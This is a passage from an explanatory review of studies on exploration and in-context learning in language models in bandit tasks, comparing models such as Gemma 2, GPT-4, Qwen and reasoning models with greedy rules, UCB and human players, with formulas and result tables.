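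The models left many buttons untouched. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the ten buttons and the two larger models tried 65 percent. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried just 45 percent, and they rarely added a new button after the first ten rounds. They explored less than the greedy rule in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' calculation, which tries every option once.

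Schmied and colleagues then told the largest model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of every button and act on the result. The calculation in one of the model's answers used

$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar{r}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where $\bar{r}(a)$ is the button's average reward, $n(a)$ is how often the model has pressed it, and $t$ is the number of rounds. For an untried button $n(a)$ is zero and the bonus is infinite, so UCB tries every button before it repeats any. In the example, the model gave blue a value of 1.17 and green 1.47, and wrote that the untried buttons had infinite values and would be explored later. It then picked green, explaining that green had the highest value.

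Schmied and colleagues found that the model correctly calculated which button to choose in 87 percent of cases. In those cases, it still made the greedy choice 58 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent) and the choice UCB required only 21 percent of the time. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

These figures show a real gap, but it is narrower than its name suggests and mostly concerns one step of the algorithm. Schmied and colleagues count a choice as greedy if it has the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried, and as optimal if it has the highest value overall. Once the model has tried every button, these are the same choice and it counts as optimal, so every choice counted as greedy was made while at least one button was untried. A model that never tries the last few buttons repeats the same mistake in every round, and it can get the calculation right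 just by writing that an untried button has infinite value.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they made the largest Gemma 2 model try every button at the start, it came close to UCB. But fifty rounds is not many for ten noisy buttons, so this result doesn't show that the model would return to a good button after an unlucky start.

The wording of the goal can also matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) reports that older models settled on one arm too early less often when the prompt told them to maximise reward "by finding out" which arm was best, instead of by pulling the best arm. GPT-4 still struggled when the two arms' success rates differed by only 0.2.

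### What training on bandits changes

Researchers have tried to remove this greediness by training models on bandit tasks. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 write out its reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning and choices that led to reward. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model missed less reward, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Giving an extra reward during training for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising that share from 50 to 70 percent.

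A model can also score better by becoming greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on five-armed bandits. They trained some versions on worked examples of UCB, some on the rewards from the task, and some on a reward for matching UCB's choice. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model did in 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column gives the share of games in which the model never chose the best arm after round 150.

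| Chooser | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Rounds on the arm with the best average | Gave up the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on task rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |

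The untrained model was not greedy by these measures. It kept trying inferior arms, and training made it exploit what it had learned. The number of games with abandoned arms rose modestly, from none of 64 to six in the worst case, compared with three for UCB.

The table may also explain why training on reward doesn't stop models from choosing greedily. The pure greedy rule permanently gave up the best arm in a quarter of the games but earned almost as much on average as UCB. Training that raises average reward therefore does little to correct this mistake.

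The model that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB changed the formula along the way. Standard UCB, in the version they used, adds the bonus on the left, whereas the trained model's written reasoning nearly always used the one on the right:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}} \qquad\qquad C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

With the constant $C$ set to 0.5, the standard bonus for an arm tried twice rises from 0.54 in round 10 to 0.84 in round 300, so the arm eventually gets another chance. The trained model's bonus stays at 0.37 until the model picks the arm again, so the model may never retry an arm that gave two bad results. When the model departed from this formula, it made the greedy choice more than 86 percent of the time.

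### Tests of newer models

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports early commitment in GPT-5 as well as in GPT-4 and a small Qwen model. In each round, the model handed an arithmetic question to one of two assistants after seeing both of their records. One assistant answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to use one assistant almost exclusively, and in many runs it was the worse one. Some wrong preferences are unavoidable, because 50 rounds are too few to tell 60 from 50 percent reliably. But the UCB algorithm's choices in the same task were less extreme and favoured the better assistant.

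Other recent models do explore when the task is simple. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three options with meaningless labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B missed about 15 and 16 percent as much reward as the worst possible play would, compared with 15 percent for UCB. The payouts had no random variation, so one try of each option revealed what it paid. The result shows that the models tried all three options, which many older models failed to do with ten, but it can't show whether they would return to an option after bad luck.

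More capable models can also err in the other direction. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000 simulated proteins. Only the true value of the final pick counted, so re-testing a favourite was useful only for learning more about it. On the main version of the task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 percent of their measurements for re-testing. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 percent. All five ended with a worse pick than a basic scripted strategy, which used about 24 percent.

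In Karim and Keon's study, the three models that re-tested most apparently did so because they had run short of new candidates worth naming, rather than out of greed or habit. They re-tested less when given a list of untried candidates, while a tidy summary of their own readings changed little. A bandit prompt lists every option, so this explanation can't cover the earlier failures. The low figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a reason not to apply a single label to all models, because its main fault was trusting single lucky readings.

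On longer and less artificial tasks, *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found poor exploration in 38, typically because the model settled too soon on a mediocre strategy. The paper looked only at failures, so the figure doesn't show how common poor exploration is. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a task that separates gathering evidence from interpreting it, and found that people gathered evidence better than every model tested.

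### Greedy rule or habit

The greedy rule and habit usually predict the same choice, because the option with the best average is normally also the one the subject has chosen most. Schmied and colleagues separated them by inserting up to 100 repetitions of one option into the model's history, regardless of its reward. The smallest Gemma 2 was closer to habit, choosing the repeated option 96 percent of the time even when another had a better average. The largest was closer to the greedy rule, as it chose the repeated option only 14 percent of the time and leaned towards the one with the best average. Binz and Schulz had suspected the same tendency to copy repeated text in GPT-3, and Schmied and colleagues also trace it to training on text.

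GPT-4 either stuck with one button or chose greedily, depending on how the prompt presented past rounds. Given the raw list of rounds, it stayed on one button for long stretches, often when another had a better average. Given a shorter summary with the averages already calculated, it chose greedily in 99 percent of rounds. The summary removed most of what looked like habit, but GPT-4 still failed to explore.

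The models' behavior only loosely resembles human habit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier data in which people choosing between two equally good options picked each about half the time, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If those shares follow a bell curve, about one person in ten would choose the same option at least 80 percent of the time, whereas the models did so in more than nine in ten runs. People in the horizon task also explore more when they have more choices left, which neither habit nor the greedy rule would make them do.

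Greedy choice could still account for some of the asymmetric updating in earlier experiments. A greedy chooser keeps a plain average of each option's rewards, so it learns equally from better- and worse-than-expected outcomes, and its learning rate falls as outcomes accumulate. Fitting its choices with a model that assumes constant learning rates could make it look biased, as happened with Godara's simulated learners.

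However, the greedy rule can't explain relative value bias. A chooser that compared average payouts would take a machine that paid 21 dollars on average over one that paid 18, but GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the lower-paying machine when the difference was that small.

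## The case that the prompt sets the learning strategy

Several of the results so far changed with the prompt. GPT-4 stuck to one button when it saw a raw list of past rounds but chose greedily when it saw a summary. Spelling out comparisons more than doubled the weight that language models gave to relative reward. Perhaps language models have no fixed way of learning, and the prompt determines which strategy they use.

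### Fitting five lines in a row

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) gets better at learning new tasks after seeing earlier tasks of the same kind in one prompt. They call this meta-in-context learning. The model is old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

The first task was line-fitting. The prompt described five machines that each turn an input into an output, and GPT-3 had to predict each machine's outputs one at a time, seeing the correct answer after each prediction. In one example, a machine had turned inputs of 52 and 18 into outputs of −209 and −138, and the next input was 60. The straight line through those two points gives about −226, but the prompt didn't mention that the machines followed straight lines.

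In preliminary runs, GPT-3 tended to predict positive outputs that rise with the input. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore chose lines that did the opposite, with slopes averaging −2 and intercepts close to −100. Over 100 simulated runs, GPT-3's predictions improved both within each task and from one task to the next. To measure GPT-3's expectations for a new machine, they had it predict 20 outputs in a row, feeding its own predictions back to it. Before the first task, it predicted rising, positive outputs. After two tasks it predicted falling, negative ones, and after three the intercept of its predictions had moved towards −100.

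This is weaker evidence of learning to learn than it may seem. The intercepts had a standard deviation of only 1, so GPT-3 could improve a lot by carrying a single number from one machine to the next. In another experiment with 42 real data sets, most of the improvement came from a better first guess, which GPT-3 made before seeing any example from the new task. The earlier tasks also helped more when they resembled the new one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on these data sets but predicted slightly less accurately.

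### Five casinos in a row

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran 500 simulations of the bandit version, which had five casinos, each with two slot machines and ten trials. The machines' average payouts varied around zero with a standard deviation of 8 points, and single payouts varied around each machine's average by about 5.7. The record of earlier casinos stayed in the prompt.

Within a casino, regret fell over the first four trials and then levelled off. It also fell from casino to casino, although the estimated effect of trial number was about seven times that of casino number. GPT-3 initially did worse than both the greedy rule and UCB, but after four casinos it matched the greedy rule and was only slightly behind UCB.

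Before each casino, the researchers asked GPT-3 to estimate how rewarding a machine would be. Its estimates before the first casino averaged 545 points with a standard deviation of 6,359, so a few enormous guesses must have dominated the average. By the end, they averaged 6.5 with a standard deviation of 4.4, which is much closer to the true distribution. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this a close match, but the true distribution is centred on zero and wider, so GPT-3's estimates were still too high on average and too narrowly spread.

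Some optimism is reasonable, because players return to machines that pay well and the record therefore contains more good payouts than bad ones. A player who always picked the better of the two machines would see an average payout of

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 4.5$$

GPT-3's expectation was higher even than that.

### Splitting a choice into three parts

To find out whether GPT-3's strategy had changed too, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a regression that Samuel Gershman had proposed for studying human exploration. It first calculates what an ideal learner would believe about each machine after the payouts so far. That belief is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which shrinks as the learner sees more payouts. The regression then predicts the next choice from three quantities:

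$$p(\text{machine 1}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\,RU + w_3\,\frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

$$V = \mu_1 - \mu_2 \qquad RU = \sigma_1 - \sigma_2 \qquad TU = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

The function $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent and 1 becomes 84 percent. $V$ is the difference in expected value, $RU$ is the relative uncertainty and $TU$ is the total uncertainty.

A chooser with a weight only on $V$ behaves much like the softmax rule, and a larger weight makes it greedier. Adding a positive weight on $RU$ gives a version of UCB. A weight of 1 on $V/TU$ and zero elsewhere is exactly Thompson sampling. The difference between Thompson sampling's two random draws has mean $V$ and standard deviation $TU$, so it picks machine 1 with probability $\Phi(V/TU)$. For example, if machine 1 looks 2 points better and the standard deviations are 4 and 3, then $TU$ is 5 and Thompson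 sampling picks machine 1 about 66 percent of the time. Halving both standard deviations raises this to 79 percent.

| Quantity | Positive weight means | GPT-3's weight | Change over casinos |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Follows expected value | 0.307 | +0.128 |
| $RU$ | Seeks the uncertain machine (directed exploration) | −0.160 | +0.046 |
| $V/TU$ | Chooses more randomly when uncertain (random exploration) | −0.400 | – |

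GPT-3 thus avoided uncertain machines and became greedier with practice, while its aversion to uncertainty weakened slightly. The weight of −0.400 is doubtful, because the test statistic printed beside it would fit a weight of about −0.07. Even a weight of −0.07 has the opposite sign to the one Thompson sampling would produce.

A change in these weights does not prove that the strategy changed. The regression estimates beliefs from the payouts, not from what GPT-3 said it expected. A greedy chooser that expects 545 points from every untried machine will leave its first machine after a payout of 4 and try the other. If it expects only 6.5, it will stay whenever the first payout is higher. The same rule would therefore look more exploratory in the first casino than in the fifth. But GPT-3 avoided uncertain machines from the start, so the huge rewards it said it expected probably had little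 influence on its choices.

### Practised people and unpractised models

Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that people in psychology experiments usually do many learning tasks in a row, while researchers usually test language models on one task at a time. In the horizon task, a person plays about 320 games, but Binz and Schulz's prompt contained only one. Schubert and colleagues put each of the 16 casinos in Claude's second task into a separate prompt. These studies therefore compare people who have practised with a model that hasn't.

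Giving models the same practice as people would be fairer but would not necessarily make them more human-like. GPT-3 earned more with practice mainly by exploiting more consistently, whereas people in the horizon task explore when they have many choices left. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested no people, so they could not check whether people's strategies change in the same way over five casinos. Fitting learning rates separately to the first and last casinos would show whether asymmetric updating also depends on practice.

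### Moods and roles

Other researchers changed the prompt without adding any information about the task. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, had GPT-3.5 write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a neutral fact. They put each of the nine texts before a two-armed bandit task and ran 200 games of ten trials per text.

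GPT-3.5 earned more after the happy texts than after the anxious ones. It also followed expected value more closely and explored less, on measures of both random and directed exploration. The comparison with neutral texts is unclear because the paper reports no significant difference in reward between the anxious and neutral conditions, but prints a significant p-value (0.003) beside that statement. This makes it hard to tell whether the anxious texts lowered reward or the happy texts raised it. Each mood had only three texts, so the effect may be specific to those texts.

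Across all conditions, GPT-3.5 favored uncertain machines, with a weight of 0.44 on relative uncertainty, whereas GPT-3 had avoided them. The payouts in this task were also much less noisy, so either the model or the task could explain the reversal.

A later study by Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, found that emotion did not significantly change how well models chose, on average. It asked four small open models to imagine an emotional scene before playing the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 dollars per card but lose money overall because of large penalties, while the other two pay 50 dollars per card and make money overall.

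Anger did affect early exploration, but in opposite directions depending on the model. When the models received only a list of past rounds, two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds after an angry scene, while GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B tried more. Anger also made one of the Qwen models settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier. Prompts can clearly shift exploration, but the direction of the shift may differ between models.

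Assigned roles had a more orderly effect. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) told the open model Vicuna-13B to answer as if it were a person of a given age. For each age, they ran 2,000 games with each of six prompt wordings. As the assigned age rose from 2 to 20, the model earned more reward, followed expected value more closely and sought uncertainty (directed exploration) less. Between 20 and 60, age had no significant effect on reward. Salewski and colleagues note that real children also show more directed exploration than adults.

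Changing the stated age was enough to shift the fitted parameter, so it is hard to interpret the parameter as a trait of the model. The result is also weak evidence that Vicuna learns as children do, because a model could produce the same trend by drawing on common ideas about children from its training text.

### Labels and negative payouts

Austin and colleagues found much larger effects when they gave the options meaningful names. Their three options paid 75, 50 and 25 points, again without random variation. When the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the payouts, Qwen3-32B had no regret in the plain bandit task. When the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst options, its regret was 79 percent of the possible maximum, compared with 16 percent when the labels were meaningless.

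A label such as "Highest" is a reasonable clue for a first choice, but Qwen kept relying on it when trying each option once would have shown that it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected. Its regret was 27 percent under the swapped labels, but rose to 56 percent in a clothing task where the labels drew on general knowledge. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

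The models also explored more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 points from every payout. The subtraction leaves the differences between options unchanged, so a learner that relied only on those differences would behave as before. Qwen and the open model OLMo became much more likely to switch when the first payout was below zero.

A fixed rule could partly explain this effect. Suppose a greedy chooser starts by expecting zero from every option. If its first option pays 75, it will never switch. If its first option pays −25, every untried option looks better, and it will try all three. The prompt changes how the payouts compare with the starting expectation, but the rule stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and Gemini tried all three options even with positive payouts when the labels were random strings.

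### A small change to the horizon task

*Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) makes the most direct claim that a prompt can turn non-human behaviour into human behaviour. They gave three OpenAI models the horizon task and changed the answer line to "Thinking step by step I choose Machine", which mentions reasoning but leaves no space to write it out. With this wording, regret fell over the six free choices even for text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version that had not shown this pattern before. The regret curve for GPT-3.5 came closest to the human one.

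Loya and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's non-human behaviour "vanishes" with simple changes to the prompt, but their measure, falling regret, cannot support that. Regret falls when a model chooses better as the game goes on, which could happen because it started with poor or random choices. The changed wording increased regret overall. Directed exploration would be better evidence, but GPT-3 showed none under any of Binz and Schulz's wordings. Loya and colleagues also compared the prompts at whichever sampling temperature gave each model the steepest improvement.

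### Learning from reward in longer prompts

If the prompt could impose any strategy, the rewards in it might hardly matter. Later studies tested this by removing or altering the rewards. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort texts into categories and told them only whether each guess was right. In a task with 77 categories of banking queries, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2 to 72.2 percent correct. The gains almost disappeared when the researchers removed or reversed the feedback.

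The models learned well only when the prompt left out their wrong guesses. The standard method failed when the prompt included both right and wrong guesses, so the wrong ones must have interfered. The result resembles asymmetric updating, and giving successes more weight makes sense here because a right guess reveals the category while a wrong one rules out just one of 77. But a learner that merely gave failures little weight would have done equally well with the full record, which also contained successes. A tendency to copy repeated text could explain the interference. The models could still learn something despite the failures when each prompt contained only a random sample of past guesses.

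Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, found that the record of rewards mattered more than the instructions about how to use it. GPT-4.1 repeatedly tried to combine four numbers into 24, with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. After 50 attempts it had solved 90 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 49 percent for independent attempts. An instruction to build on the best earlier answers worked about as well as one that alternated between exploring and exploiting. Removing the scores, or keeping only the last three attempts, worsened the results. This shows that the scores in the record guided later answers, although GPT-4.1 assigned them itself, unlike the hidden payouts in a bandit task.

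Some researchers now train models to explore across repeated attempts at a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training that rewards success over several attempts, so that early exploration can help the model succeed later. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a similar set-up and keeps the full transcript of earlier attempts in the prompt. This work is based on the assumption that a suitable prompt alone does not reliably produce exploration.

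### Patterns that survive rewording

In one sense, every language model has a fixed strategy, because its weights do not change and the same prompt always produces the same probabilities. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, explain why those probabilities depend so much on context. They define in-context learning as any use of earlier text to improve later predictions, including the use of instructions and roles as well as worked examples. Nothing in this kind of training would lead a model to use only the list of payouts and ignore the story around it.

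The question is therefore whether any simple description of a model's learning holds across prompts, and some do. Claude's asymmetric updating persisted in six variants of Schubert and colleagues' task. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the comparison prompt strongly increased relative value bias but hardly changed the learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes. However, these variants had much in common, and Wang and colleagues, who found rigid choices at most sampling settings, used only one wording of the prompt.

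Models can respond consistently to how a prompt frames a choice, even when its phrasing changes. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that describing the same risks as gains or as losses shifted the advice of all seven models tested. When the researchers rewrote 40 scenarios in a conversational style for three of the models, the average shift stayed at 0.363 on the study's risk scale. The prompts stated the probabilities, so this is not evidence about learning.

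A similar experiment could test whether negative payouts change a model's strategy or only how the payouts compare with its starting expectations. The prompt would state the lowest and highest possible payouts before the first choice. If the model explores more because it starts out expecting payouts of about zero, the extra exploration should disappear when the prompt gives −25 as the maximum. If it remains, the model is responding to the negative numbers themselves.

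## Whether reasoning makes exploration more human

Many of the models that explored badly had to answer immediately, and written reasoning was one of the aids that helped GPT-4 on the five-button task. The older results may therefore not apply to models trained to reason before they answer.

Three studies compared reasoning models with people and got different results, in large part because their tasks reward different kinds of search. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning brought exploration up to human levels in an easy bandit task but not in a harder one. Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning mainly helped models interpret evidence and helped much less with how they gathered it. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, reported that one reasoning model explored a video game far better than people did.

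### Two machines for ten rounds

In the easier task, 45 online participants each played 20 games of ten rounds, with two new slot machines in every game. The machines' averages varied around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual payouts varied around each average by about 3. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 games for each language model and setting. They either told three ordinary models to answer without explaining or let them "think out loud" first. For two reasoning models, they kept the prompt the same and turned the built-in reasoning down or up. They told the models in every prompt that they were "a real human agent", so this instruction alone can't explain a difference between settings.

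They then fitted a softmax rule with two extra terms:

$$p(a) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,[\,V(a) + A\,S(a) + h\,L(a)\,]\right)$$

Here $V(a)$ is what an ideal learner would expect from machine $a$, and $S(a)$ is the standard deviation of that belief. $L(a)$ is 1 for the machine played last and 0 for the other. As before, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $A$ the information bonus, while $h$ is the tendency to repeat the last choice.

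Suppose the first machine pays 5.5 points. An ideal learner expects 5 points from it, with a standard deviation of 3, and 0 points from the untried machine, with a standard deviation of 10. People's fitted bonus of 1.08 adds about 7.5 points to the untried machine's relative value, and their repetition bonus subtracts 1.1. The fitted rule therefore predicts that people will try the second machine 65 percent of the time. The table gives the corresponding predictions for the language models. In each cell, the first number is without reasoning (or with little, for o3-mini) and the second is with more reasoning.

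| Chooser | $\beta$ | Information bonus $A$ | Tries the second machine | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 18% → 23% | 13.5 → 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 14% → 80% | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 13% → 97% | 10.9 → 16.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 45% → 97% | 11.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 32% → 75% | 19.7 → 15.7 |
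| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 65% | 11.3 |

Reasoning raised the information bonus in all five models and made their choices less random. Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the human average on both measures. Others exceeded it, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, had a bonus of 3.61. The bonus also varies among people, with a standard deviation of about 0.85. If their values follow a bell curve, about one person in 18 explores less than GPT-4o-mini did without reasoning, and hardly anyone explores as much as DeepSeek-R1.

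More exploration did not always mean better play, and regret rose in three of the five models. The average gap between the two machines is

$$\frac{2 \times 10}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 11.3$$

points. A player who tries both machines once and then always picks the better one loses one play of the worse machine, or 11.3 points on average, which is what people lost. Most of the reasoning models lost 14 to 17 points, so they probably went back to the worse machine more often than a ten-round game justifies. Longer games reward such checking. When Zhang and colleagues extended the task to 300 rounds, without human participants, the models that reasoned most came close to UCB's regret.

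Unlike the horizon task, this design can't show whether exploration depends on the number of choices left, so a large information bonus could also reflect a constant preference for unfamiliar machines.

Which model looks most human also depends on the fitted equation. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the regression that Coda-Forno and colleagues had used for GPT-3, which has weights for expected value, relative uncertainty and total uncertainty. People's weights were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.88. Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning nearly matched them, at 0.02, 0.15 and 0.72, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had weights of −0.36, 0.25 and 2.11. The regression predicted the choices of all three slightly better than the softmax rule did, so there is no strong reason to prefer the softmax result.

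### Four machines that drift

In the harder task, four machines start with averages of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. The averages then drift at random for 300 rounds, with a weak tendency to move towards 50. A machine that gave few points early may later be the best, so a good player has to check neglected machines from time to time. The human data came from 31 men, mostly university students, who had taken a placebo in a drug study. Each language model played 15 times per setting.

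| Chooser | Information bonus $A$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −8.0 → −10.5 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 → −2.8 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 → −3.5 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | −6.6 → −4.2 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.2 → −2.9 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (always reasons) | −2.5 | 1,532 |
| UCB | −10.0 | 2,308 |
| People | 0.9 | 1,509 |

Reasoning greatly improved the scores. Three models did about as well as people, within the uncertainty of 15 runs. But every language model had a negative information bonus, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the reasoning models did almost no directed exploration here.

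The value for UCB casts doubt on that conclusion. UCB is designed to favor uncertain machines, but its fitted bonus is about as negative as the lowest bonus among the language models. This is probably because the two rules define uncertainty differently. UCB bases uncertainty on how often it has played a machine and assumes that the machine's average stays the same. The fitted rule assumes that averages drift, so a machine becomes more uncertain the longer a player goes without playing it. A player who believes that the averages are fixed will leave such machines alone and appear to avoid uncertainty.

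The language models may have made the same assumption. Their prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not explain that the averages would change. Like UCB, the models chose the best-looking machine most often around round 50 and less often afterwards, whereas people chose it at a fairly steady rate. Zhang and colleagues also think that the models and UCB committed early because they treated the rewards as fixed. The negative bonus is therefore better evidence that the models failed to allow for change than that they were averse to uncertainty.

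People's information bonus also depends heavily on the repetition term. When Zhang and colleagues left that term out of the rule, the bonus fell from 0.88 to 0.16, with an uncertainty of 0.15. With the drift settings they report, a long-neglected machine has a standard deviation about 7 points higher than one the player chooses every round. That gives the neglected machine an advantage of about 6 points in people's choices, while the repetition bonus gives the machine they chose last an advantage of 5.5. These advantages nearly cancel, so fitting a rule without the repetition term shows little directed exploration in people either.

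### Gathering evidence and using it

In a bandit task, a low score could come from poor exploration or from misreading the results. Guiomar and colleagues separated the two with a four-button task. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red half the time. The subject presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons unavailable in any round, and is scored only on naming the biased button at the end.

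They collected 100 games from each of 46 people in a live competition and at least 1,400 games from each language model and setting. People named the right button about 61 percent of the time. Even the best possible player would be right only 67.8 percent of the time, because short games often provide too little evidence.

To find out where a subject loses accuracy, Guiomar and colleagues kept the subject's own presses and outcomes but let an ideal observer give the final answer. If $P_{\text{best}}$ is the best possible success rate, $P_{\text{ideal}}$ the ideal observer's success rate with the subject's evidence, and $P_{\text{actual}}$ the subject's own, then

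$$P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{actual}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{sampling loss}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{ideal}} - P_{\text{actual}})}_{\text{inference loss}}$$

The ideal observer uses Bayes' rule. Each red outcome multiplies the odds on a button by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so one green outcome counts against a button almost as much as three reds count for it. In one 15-round game, button A had shown three reds and one green, C five reds and two greens, and B and D one of each. The odds are in the proportions

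$$A: 1.8^3 \times 0.2 = 1.17 \qquad C: 1.8^5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.76 \qquad B, D: 1.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

which makes A the best answer, with a probability of 44 percent against 29 percent for C. With little reasoning, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b noted that C had shown red twice and answered C. With extended reasoning, it listed all 15 outcomes, calculated each button's share of reds and correctly answered A. Its method was still not Bayes' rule. By share of reds, a button with one red from one press beats a button with nine reds from ten, although the second is far more likely to be the biased one.

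Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with both low and extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average and the sampling loss by only 3.0.

| | Sampling loss (points) | Inference loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models, low reasoning | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Same models, extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The contrast is smaller in relative terms, because the models had less sampling loss to remove. Reasoning removed about four fifths of their inference loss and more than a third of their sampling loss. Every model still sampled worse than people, though the difference was not significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning (a loss of 2.8 points, against 1.5 for people). More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. With extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (word fragments)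 for each press and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet the final answer improved more.

A model could waste a round by naming an unavailable button, whereas the human participants' screen did not let them press one. Guiomar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the games in which this happened. The improvements were similar to those in the full comparison, at 10.4 and 3.9 points.

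### Memory and strategy

To describe how subjects reached their answers, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model that allows for departures from Bayes' rule. A memory parameter $\lambda$ determines how much weight the outcome of round $u$ still has at round $t$:

$$w_{t,u} = \begin{cases} e^{-\lambda(t-u)} & \lambda > 0 \quad \text{(older evidence fades)} \\ 1 & \lambda = 0 \quad \text{(all evidence counts equally)} \\ e^{\lambda(u-1)} & \lambda < 0 \quad \text{(early evidence dominates)} \end{cases}$$

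Two strategy parameters describe how beliefs become choices. With perfect memory and no preference for particular letters, the chance of naming button $k$ at the end is proportional to its Bayesian probability raised to a power $\kappa$:

$$P(k) \propto p_k^{\,\kappa}$$

At $\kappa = 1$, a subject who thinks a button is 44 percent likely names it 44 percent of the time. Higher values move the subject towards always naming the most likely button. During sampling, the power starts low and rises to a maximum $g$ in the last round.

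| Chooser | Memory $\lambda$ | Sampling $g$ | Final answer $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible player | −0.004 | 3.76 | 10.51 |
| People | 0.081 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | −0.037 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | −0.005 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | −2.337 | 2.04 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b, extended reasoning | −0.047 | 0.45 | 1.60 |

People forget slightly. In the fitted model, an outcome from ten rounds ago counts 44 percent as much as a new one. For gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning, the second outcome counts only a tenth as much as the first, so its initial estimate hardly changes. Extended reasoning almost removes this distortion.

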